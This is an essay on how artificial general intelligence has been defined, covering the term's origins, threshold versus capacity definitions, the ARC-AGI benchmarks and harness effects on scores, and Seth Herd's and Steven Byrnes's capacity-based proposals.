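# Defining artificial general intelligence by a set of cognitive capacities

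## What "artificial general intelligence" has meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can deal with problems across many fields, roughly as a person can. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, programs that can do little beyond a single task such as playing chess, recognising speech or diagnosing a disease. Companies such as OpenAI present AGI as the final goal of their work and some governments now mention it in their strategies, but few experts agree on what it is, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. Some define it by the level of performance a system must reach, and others by the mental abilities it must have, such as reasoning, memory or learning from experience.

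The choice of definition matters because two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023 Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that both sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what GPT-4 had done. They disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

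### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories, or an arms industry run entirely by AI, would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise. He used the term for the kind of AI that could run such an industry, which he described as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence that the job does not require. He cared whether they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning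 a battle.

Gubrud's sentence already combines an ability (handling general knowledge) with a range of work. The work mattered more for his purpose, because a defence planner cares whether the factory runs without people and hardly at all whether the machine in charge understands itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes the sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a general account of intelligence than it was.

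The term spread from a second coinage a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers, were editing a collection of papers on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends asking for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that it was "2002 or so". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

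Goertzel and Pennachin chose not to use "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for much the same thing, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", sounds disparaging when applied to programs as good as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel conceded that "general" had a drawback too, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality can only be a matter of degree.

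The new name was also a criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and lost sight of its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". It implied that only some researchers were pursuing the real goal and the rest were wasting their time, although some of the work on games that was dismissed as frivolous later helped the field advance.

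### The 2007 book

The collection *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) came out in hardcover at the end of November 2006, with 2007 as its copyright year. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin say they are naming a body of research that had no name. They define AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve many kinds of complex problems in many settings, and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were built.

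Breadth is one element of that description among several. The book's opening chapter, by Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the others a good deal of weight. Drawing on psychologists' accounts of human intelligence, they list five things an AGI should have:

- the ability to solve problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense in which a human can;
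- most probably, special efficiency in some particular domains;
- the ability to use its general and its specialised intelligence together, in a unified way;
- the ability to learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- the ability to get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them.

They insist on learning, and hold that only a system that can learn, above all by itself and bit by bit, can be intelligent. They also judge that older projects fall short because each lacks a required capacity, whatever else it can do. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into subgoals until simple rules could deal with each one, solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it did not learn, so they do not count its problems as general. Soar, Allen Newell's long-running attempt at a unified model of cognition, falls short because its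 builders did not give it "a real autonomy or self-understanding".

Pennachin and Goertzel allowed that the list might be too human-centred, and that a machine with enough purely general intelligence might manage without the specialised parts.

### The move towards performance

Legg himself soon took a different approach. In 2007, he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls this definition powerful for building theory but says it does not address the resources and conditions under which a real system has to work. The definition does not require self-understanding. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, Legg and Hutter thought criteria of that sort were too narrow because a machine might be intelligent without going through the same mental processes as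 humans.

Other definitions were based on jobs. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Although he measured performance, he wanted to build "educable" systems that could learn a job as a person does. Surveys of experts used a similar standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that does at least as well as an ordinary worker in most occupations. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Over time, definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, Mitchell told Scientific American, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a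 person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

*agi (disambiguation)* describes the trend as a drift towards the "measurable, practical, and achievable", and mentions two unflattering explanations, that the companies have turned from grand visions to products or that they have narrowed the definition to fit the models they already have. A more innocent reason is that anyone forecasting the arrival of AGI needs an event that an outsider could check, and self-understanding is hard to check from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, therefore uses a definition of AGI close to the completion of economically valuable tasks.

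The older elements never quite disappeared. OpenAI's charter still requires "highly autonomous" systems. The DeepMind grading of 2023 mentions learning new skills, though as one more task on which to compare machines with people. François Chollet, a critic of performance measures, defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills that nobody designed or trained it for. Recently, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, and then Burnell and colleagues went back to psychology for lists of abilities. The list by Burnell and colleagues includes learning, memory and metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and steering it.

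### Thresholds and capacities

Under a threshold definition, a system is AGI once its performance on tests, tasks or paid work reaches a stated level. Under a capacity definition, it is AGI if it has a stated set of cognitive capacities, which are general abilities, such as reasoning or memory, that a mind uses across many tasks.

A driving test shows the difference between meeting a threshold and having a set of abilities. A learner meets the threshold by driving for about half an hour without a serious fault. Driving draws on many abilities: watching several things at once, judging speed, guessing what a cyclist will do next, noticing one's own tiredness, and getting used to the roads of a strange city. A pass is fair evidence that a person has these abilities, because someone who lacked them would rarely pass. It would be much weaker evidence for a machine that had rehearsed the examiner's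 route ten thousand times and had never seen snow. A person can also have the abilities and still fail, for example because of nerves.

This distinction is separate from the one between what a system does and how it works inside. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) divides the whole debate into definitions by external performance and definitions by internal process, and favors process. But a capacity definition need not make any claim about inner workings. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among their ten faculties, yet they consider only what a system can accomplish and leave the mechanism open. Capacity definitions also have to specify how much of each capacity is enough, since memory and reasoning come in degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard. Capacity definitions differ from threshold definitions in what they measure, and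 therefore in what a gap in the results means. A system that does 95 percent of jobs may have passed a threshold, but if the missing 5 percent are all the jobs that require learning something over several months, a capacity definition that includes learning will exclude it.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most present disputes about AGI concern language models, and a few technical terms come up in nearly all of them.

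A model is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large calculation. A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Training sets the numbers used in the calculation, which are called the model's weights. The weights usually stay fixed once people start using the model, so conversations don't change them. Within a conversation, the model works from its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Anything outside the window has no effect on the answer unless it is added again.

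That something is often the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, memory and tools. A harness may save notes to a file and insert them into the context window the next day. A language model agent is a language model in a harness that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. The model writes an action, such as running code, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the window, and the model writes the next action. The word "agent" is older than this technology and has never had a settled meaning, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) shows. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook required an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals, a list close to some capacity definitions of AGI.

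A benchmark, finally, is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

The difference between a model and the system around it affects any definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and testing a bare model reveals little about the product people will use. They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Capacity definitions have the same problem. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from yesterday, but with a note-keeping harness it retains something, so anyone applying such a definition has to decide whether the candidate for AGI is the model alone or the model with its harness.

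### Reporting a meaning and proposing one

One kind of definition reports how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and is right or wrong according to what speakers say. Whether AI researchers in 2010 would have called a current chatbot AGI is a question about usage, which we can answer by reading what they wrote. The answer is likely to be mixed, since Goertzel and Pennachin warned in their preface that "general intelligence" did not mean the same thing to all researchers, and Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence alone.

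A proposed definition recommends a way of using a term. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called one form of this "explication", which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. Showing that other people use the term differently does not refute a proposal, because the person making it may already know that. We can judge a proposal by whether the new concept serves its purpose, whether people can apply it, and whether it stays close enough to the old one not to mislead.

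Aguilera Briones sees most definitions of AGI as proposals worded as descriptions, which hides the choices inside them. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort, and the verdict on a given system may depend on any of these. Aguilera Briones also expects that more evidence about what systems can do will not settle the disagreement, because the rival definitions rest on different judgements about which achievements matter. That seems right, but the proposals are still not equally good, since some purposes are clearer than others and some definitions serve their purpose badly.

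The distinction also weakens a common objection. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, a definition of general intelligence as a single quality is hard to defend. Using "AGI" for systems that have several named abilities doesn't require such a quality to exist, although the choice of those abilities over others still needs to be justified.

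Seth Herd, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), makes a proposal of this sort. He reserves the phrase "real AGI" for systems that combine deliberate reasoning, self-reflection, autonomy and learning from ongoing experience. The different definition in OpenAI's charter is therefore not an objection to his. His definition would fail if there were no good reason to group those capacities together, or if it did not help with the disputes about AI risk that led him to write it. It is closer to the 2007 book than most later definitions are, and it brings back the word "real", which Goertzel had dropped from the book's title.

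## Definitions by threshold, and what a benchmark score shows

The most quoted threshold definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apart from "highly autonomous", this is purely a comparison of results. The Charter doesn't define "most", which could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and each would give a different date for the arrival of AGI.

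OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly had a more exact standard in private. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's newer technology. Profit is easy to check once earned, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements around a mediocre chatbot, or earn very little from a system that does every office job because competitors sell the same thing at cost. Under new terms the companies announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

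*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, sets out the most careful scheme of this kind. The scheme grades systems against adults who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
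| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none |

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", which does as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI.

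Morris and colleagues based their scheme on six principles. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thought. It should measure generality as well as performance. It should include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should depend on what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it, which rules out profit as a criterion. It should use tasks that people value in real life, even where puzzles would be easier to score. It should also define stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point. They left the list of tasks to later work, so two people can use the scheme to assign the same system different levels.

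### Chollet's measure

Chollet's definition of AGI by efficiency in acquiring skills goes back to his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued there that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because practice can produce almost any amount of it. Leaving out the weights, his formula comes to roughly this, averaged over a range of tasks:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

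Generalising is harder the less the tasks resemble what the system has already met. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. They score equally on a performance measure, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run tests based on this idea, also bases its definition of AGI on it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the foundation's latest test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

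Chollet's definition doesn't fit neatly as either a threshold definition or a capacity definition. It sets a threshold, "as efficiently as a human can", and allows any mechanism for reaching it. But the threshold applies to a capacity, learning, and no level of skill on a fixed set of tasks is enough. Chollet also names only one capacity, whereas capacity definitions usually require a system to have several together.

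### The case for thresholds

People who disagree about what reasoning is can still agree that a system passed an examination or finished a week's accounting without errors. This makes thresholds useful to forecasters and to anyone writing a contract or law. Measures based on the length of the tasks a system can complete have the same advantage.

A threshold also leaves open how a system reaches it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about two hundred million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. An account of chess ability that required human-style intuition would have failed to recognize Deep Blue's ability. A list of capacities taken from human psychology could likewise overlook general intelligence that works differently from ours, a risk Pennachin and Goertzel admitted in their own list.

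Governments worried about employment or weapons also have good reason to ask what systems accomplish, which is what the Charter's definition addresses. A translator, for example, can lose work to a machine whether or not the machine reflects on its own thinking.

The Charter's threshold is nonetheless much harder to check than it looks, because nobody can test a system on most economically valuable work. People instead rely on benchmarks, and treat a score on a sample of problems as evidence of the ability those problems are supposed to represent.

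### From a score to an ability

Suppose someone builds a test T to measure an ability A, and a system scores at human level on it. To conclude that the system has A, one needs roughly these steps:

1. The system reached a human-level score on T, on problems that were new to it.
2. People who score at that level do so by using A.
3. The problems in T are a fair sample of the problems that call for A.
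4. The system solved them by using A, or by some other means that would work equally well on the rest of those problems.
5. So the system has A at about the human level, or something that does the same work.

We seldom spell out the steps from a test score to an ability when we test people, for the same reason that we trust a driving test, but each step needs its own support when we test a machine.

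It is often hard to know whether the problems were new to the model. In ARC-AGI-1, the first test in Chollet's series, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and the foundation keeps the scoring set private, so memorising answers doesn't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, though, developers can get round this by having a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the private puzzles are close to something the model has practised. The foundation believes that this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. One piece of evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that correctly matched colours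 to numbers ("Green (3)", "Magenta (6)"), although the prompt had mentioned neither the matching nor the name of the test. The trace shows that the model knew the format, but it is weaker evidence that the answers came from practice rather than reasoning.

A test can also sample too narrow a range of abilities. The first two ARC tests give the test taker all the relevant information at the start, so a system can do well without having to decide what to look at or what to aim for. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 percent on both tests in 2026 but 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The gap shows how much the older tests leave out, and anyone who had inferred human-level general reasoning from them would have badly overestimated the model's score on the newer one.

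The last difficulty is that a machine may reach the same answer in a different way. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. A person looking at the grids might notice that every shape has moved towards the red square. The difference matters because brute-force search takes far too long as the rules get longer, and a score on puzzles with short rules doesn't show this. If the search worked on every puzzle of this type, the difference wouldn't matter, which is why the fourth step allows for other means.

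### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. Each game's first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", so that a player needs only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

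The foundation wanted the games to require exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a way to reach it. Twenty-five games are public, 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models through the companies' own servers, and another 55 are reserved for a competition.

The human comparison comes from 486 members of the public who tried 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. On this basis, it states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, although a typical person would not solve them all. Romero writes that humans "reliably score >90%", which seems too high. OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

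The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, then

level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A system that needs 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs 50 gets 4 percent. The foundation stops a run at five times the human figure to save money. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the total is the average over all games. Reasoning is free, because only moves that affect the game count as actions.

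The squaring is meant to penalize brute force. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning entry was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions to find a solution by chance. It scored 12.58 percent on the hidden games. Under the final rules, a system that wins this way gets little credit, so the scoring partly protects against one way the inference can fail.

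Counting actions gives less protection against practice because it measures only the experience a system needs within a game, while Chollet's formula divides by all the system's experience, including training. A model that has trained on a hundred thousand similar games and then solves a new one in few moves will look efficient, and the foundation cannot see the training data of commercial models.

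### From below 1 percent to 99.9 percent

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline at that time was the second-best of the ten human players. A revision of the paper in April changed the baseline to the middle player among those who had finished the level, which is easier to match. It listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 percent. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25 percent in March, and the easier baseline probably explains much of the increase.

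The best results on the semi-private games then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (April revision) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | minimal interface |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | minimal interface |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | minimal interface |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

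The foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, which allowed it to explore and plan more independently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar games without ever seeing the private ones, since it developed Opus 5 after the test and its format had become public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement there. Opus 5 could name the unstated rules of a conventional game without having tried a single action. On games that put rules together in more unusual ways, though, its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did better. Ning says this fits training on games of the genre. One person's benchmark can't establish what Anthropic did, and the company has not explained the gain. But this is the right kind of check,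 because a real improvement in learning new games should also appear on other people's games.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its launch announcement also quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Kamradt was referring to the number of actions. In the more favourable harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

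It nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people deal with.

Records of Astra's play are better evidence than a score that it worked out the rules. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, listing where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps remained. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". We would expect notes like these from a player that had worked out the rules, and they make lucky search an unlikely explanation. They don't show how much practice on similar games went into Astra's training. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can work out small, unfamiliar games with fixed rules, and weaker evidence that it acquires skills in general as efficiently as people do.

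### The model or the whole system

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses retain different information. The Standard harness gives the model the game and any notes it wrote for itself, but discards its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for managing context. In OpenAI's case, these preserve private reasoning between requests and condense long histories instead of cutting off the beginning.

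The foundation originally held that the official ranking should use no harness, because a future AGI would not need outside help with new tasks. Results from Duke University supported this position. Researchers there built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while able to see a few of the public games. On one version of a public game, the model scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. On another game, it scored 0 percent either way. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games and was useless for others, so its designers deserve much of the credit for the 97.1 percent.

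In July OpenAI objected that its models were at a disadvantage for a different reason. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game again at every move. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

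The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison isn't valid because Opus 5 earned its score on a different set, the semi-private games. ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its April paper says the private games are, while its current testing policy says the public ones are.

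In response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the scores come with a clear account of settings and cost. The foundation now reports both conditions and labels them.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues against the higher figure. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol was tested under the minimal conditions, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

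The correction is right, but the headline overstates it. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent with much the same two features. The sets of games were different, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests the model also mattered a great deal. When a result needs both a good model and a good harness, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

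In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning and only 17.5 percent with a little reasoning. This may be because, with private reasoning off, the model did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn. If so, the lower scores in the Standard harness partly measure how much of its thinking the model lost between turns.

A chess player who forgot everything after each move except what he had written down might still win with good notes, but his results wouldn't be fairly comparable with those of ordinary players, who remember their plans. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 also remembered their plans, so the Provider Adapter is in this respect the fairer condition for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface.

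For threshold definitions like the Charter's, the candidate should be the whole system, because the Charter refers to "systems" and the economic effects it is concerned with come from products, which include a harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems for similar reasons. The harness may contain the solutions, as it partly did in the Duke experiment. Chollet's distinction deals with this risk reasonably well, since the important question is whether the harness also helps with problems its designers did not anticipate.

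### Better tests

A defender of thresholds can accept all these failures but attribute each to a fault in a test, and point out that better tests revealed most of them. ARC-AGI-3 showed how little the earlier ARC tests had covered, and trying the Duke harness on further games showed that its strategy didn't transfer. The remedy would then be to keep the problems private, make them unlike anything public, replace them often and report the harness. This is close to what the foundation does. It plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year and is considering how to test open-ended innovation. Chollet has suggested that this process will end, and AGI will have arrived, when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

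The defender can correctly add that defining AGI by capacities doesn't avoid the problem. Nobody can observe reasoning or memory directly, so someone who uses a capacity definition also has to infer ability from test scores, even when each capacity is tested separately.

Better tests still require a choice of capacities. The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "a moving target", and whoever builds the next test has to decide what the last one left out. When ARC-AGI-2 was no longer enough, ARC-AGI-3's designers decided that an intelligent agent needs exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. They built games that require all four together, rather than just collecting harder puzzles.

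## AGI as reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning together

Seth Herd's definition of AGI also requires four capacities together. Herd, who had spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex cognition, chose capacities that he believes work together in people, rather than deriving them from the failings of a test. He presented the idea in two posts on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* (2023) describes understanding as a mental activity that uses all four capacities at once. *Real AGI* (2024) lists them separately, gives the definition its name and states it more clearly, though the earlier post gives better reasons for it.

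### Understanding as an activity

Herd treats understanding as something one does, whereas people who argue about whether language models "really understand" often treat it as something one has or lacks. Someone who uses a term correctly may understand it in a limited sense, but people who say "I understand" usually mean that they have considered an idea, checked it against other things they know and found that it fits. To understand a tap, for instance, one might picture how moving the handle lets the water through.

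His main example is the platypus. Suppose you have just heard of this animal for the first time, and someone has told you a few facts about it. Finding out whether you understand what a platypus is might go like this:

1. You ask yourself whether you understand. You have some reason for asking, such as curiosity or a plan to hunt one, and the reason determines how much understanding is enough.
2. You imagine a platypus doing things that matter to you. This exposes what you don't know, such as whether the animal is prehistoric or alive today, and whether it is huge or small. If you have heard about the webbed feet, you may guess that it swims.
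3. You check the imagined animal against the rest of your knowledge. If you pictured it as huge, you now believe in a giant poisonous swimming animal, and it is strange that nobody ever mentioned it to you.
4. You ask a question, look for more information or change an assumption, and then you try again.

This procedure uses each of the capacities in Herd's later list. Asking whether one understands is self-reflection, the repeated imagining and checking is deliberate reasoning, the reason for asking is a goal, and the improved idea of the platypus is something learned. Herd suspects these abilities are so closely related that an AI with only some of them would be harder to build than one with all of them. The procedure works on any subject, including one's own thinking and situation, so a system that can carry it out can become self-aware in a functional sense. Herd avoided the word "sentience"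 because it suggests feelings and moral worth, which he wanted to keep out of the discussion.

The check in the third step is fallible. Herd mentions that a furred animal that lays eggs would also seem incongruous, and the platypus is one. A clash means that either the new idea or an older belief is wrong, but the clash alone doesn't settle which. That takes further investigation, so the fourth step matters as much as the thinking before it.

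Herd concedes that language models use concepts "remarkably effectively" without any such process, and that there are probably other ways to reach adequate understanding. His example therefore shows how the capacities work together in people, but leaves open whether an AI needs them to perform well.

### The definition

In 2023 Herd called an AI with active understanding "sapient", after *Homo sapiens*. He wasn't attached to the word, and a year later he replaced it with "real AGI", which stands for Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning. He put the phrase in quotation marks in his title to make clear that he was proposing a definition and made no claim about what AGI "really" is. Its parts are as follows:

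- Reasoning is the ability to trade thinking time for accuracy.
- Reflection is the ability to think about one's own thinking, which helps to organise and improve it.
- Autonomy means acting without close direction. An autonomous system has explicit goals, pursues them by flexible strategies and sets itself new subgoals on the way.
- Learning means continuous learning from experience while the system is in use. Herd counts at least four kinds in humans: working memory, the gradual learning of facts and habits, episodic memory for particular moments, and learning from reward. In 2024 he thought that language model agents had "one and a fraction" of these. The context window served as working memory, and searching through stored text was a poor version of episodic memory.

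Herd explains "entity" in only one line, saying that the word suggests a whole mind rather than a piece of a mind or a tool. He later treats it as a consequence of the other capacities, which together make a system coherent and goal-directed. If it simply follows from them, it adds nothing to the definition, but it can also be read as requiring that the capacities belong to one system and serve the same goals. That would exclude an office in which one program solves hard problems, another checks the solutions, a third assigns the work and a fourth records past mistakes, but the problem-solver never receives those records. The office has all four capacities, but nothing in it has them together. This reading doesn't require a single neural network. A language model in a harness could qualify, provided that what it learns changes how it reasons later.

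### Figuring out what one doesn't know how to do

Herd calls his definition highly similar to one by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work draws on neuroscience. Byrnes considers a system an AGI if it can figure out how to do things it doesn't yet know how to do, though he doesn't list the same capacities as Herd.

*Response to Blake Richards* explains the idea in a reply to a neuroscientist who doubted that AGI is possible. Richards started from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no learning algorithm can outperform all others on every possible task. He granted that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, but he still didn't expect one system to ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat with you about your grandmother's visit.

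Byrnes answered by putting the words "building a system for" before each item on the list. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but designing and building a system for one has a good deal in common with doing so for the other. If someone asks an AGI to fold proteins and it doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold, an existing program that does this. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, the AGI reads the textbooks and tries to invent it. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a computing cluster and thirty years for each of these jobs. It isn't outlandish to think he would manage several of them. Byrnes adds that the "general" in AGI therefore allows exceptions, as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", unlike the "general" in a general proof.

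In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes applies the same idea to robots. A person who sits down at an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot tries things and gets much better at operating it within a few hours, without anyone first having to run a research project or breed a new kind of human. Byrnes expects that one AGI design will likewise be enough for industrial design, robotics and everything else.

The two definitions would probably classify much the same systems as AGI, but they have different uses. Byrnes names the result that matters, much as Chollet emphasizes acquiring new skills, and leaves open what produces it. Herd lists the capacities AGI requires, so his definition can be used to identify which ones a given system lacks. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, combines the two approaches by describing AGI as an artificial scientist and concluding that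 it would need autonomy, agency, motives and the ability to learn cause and effect.

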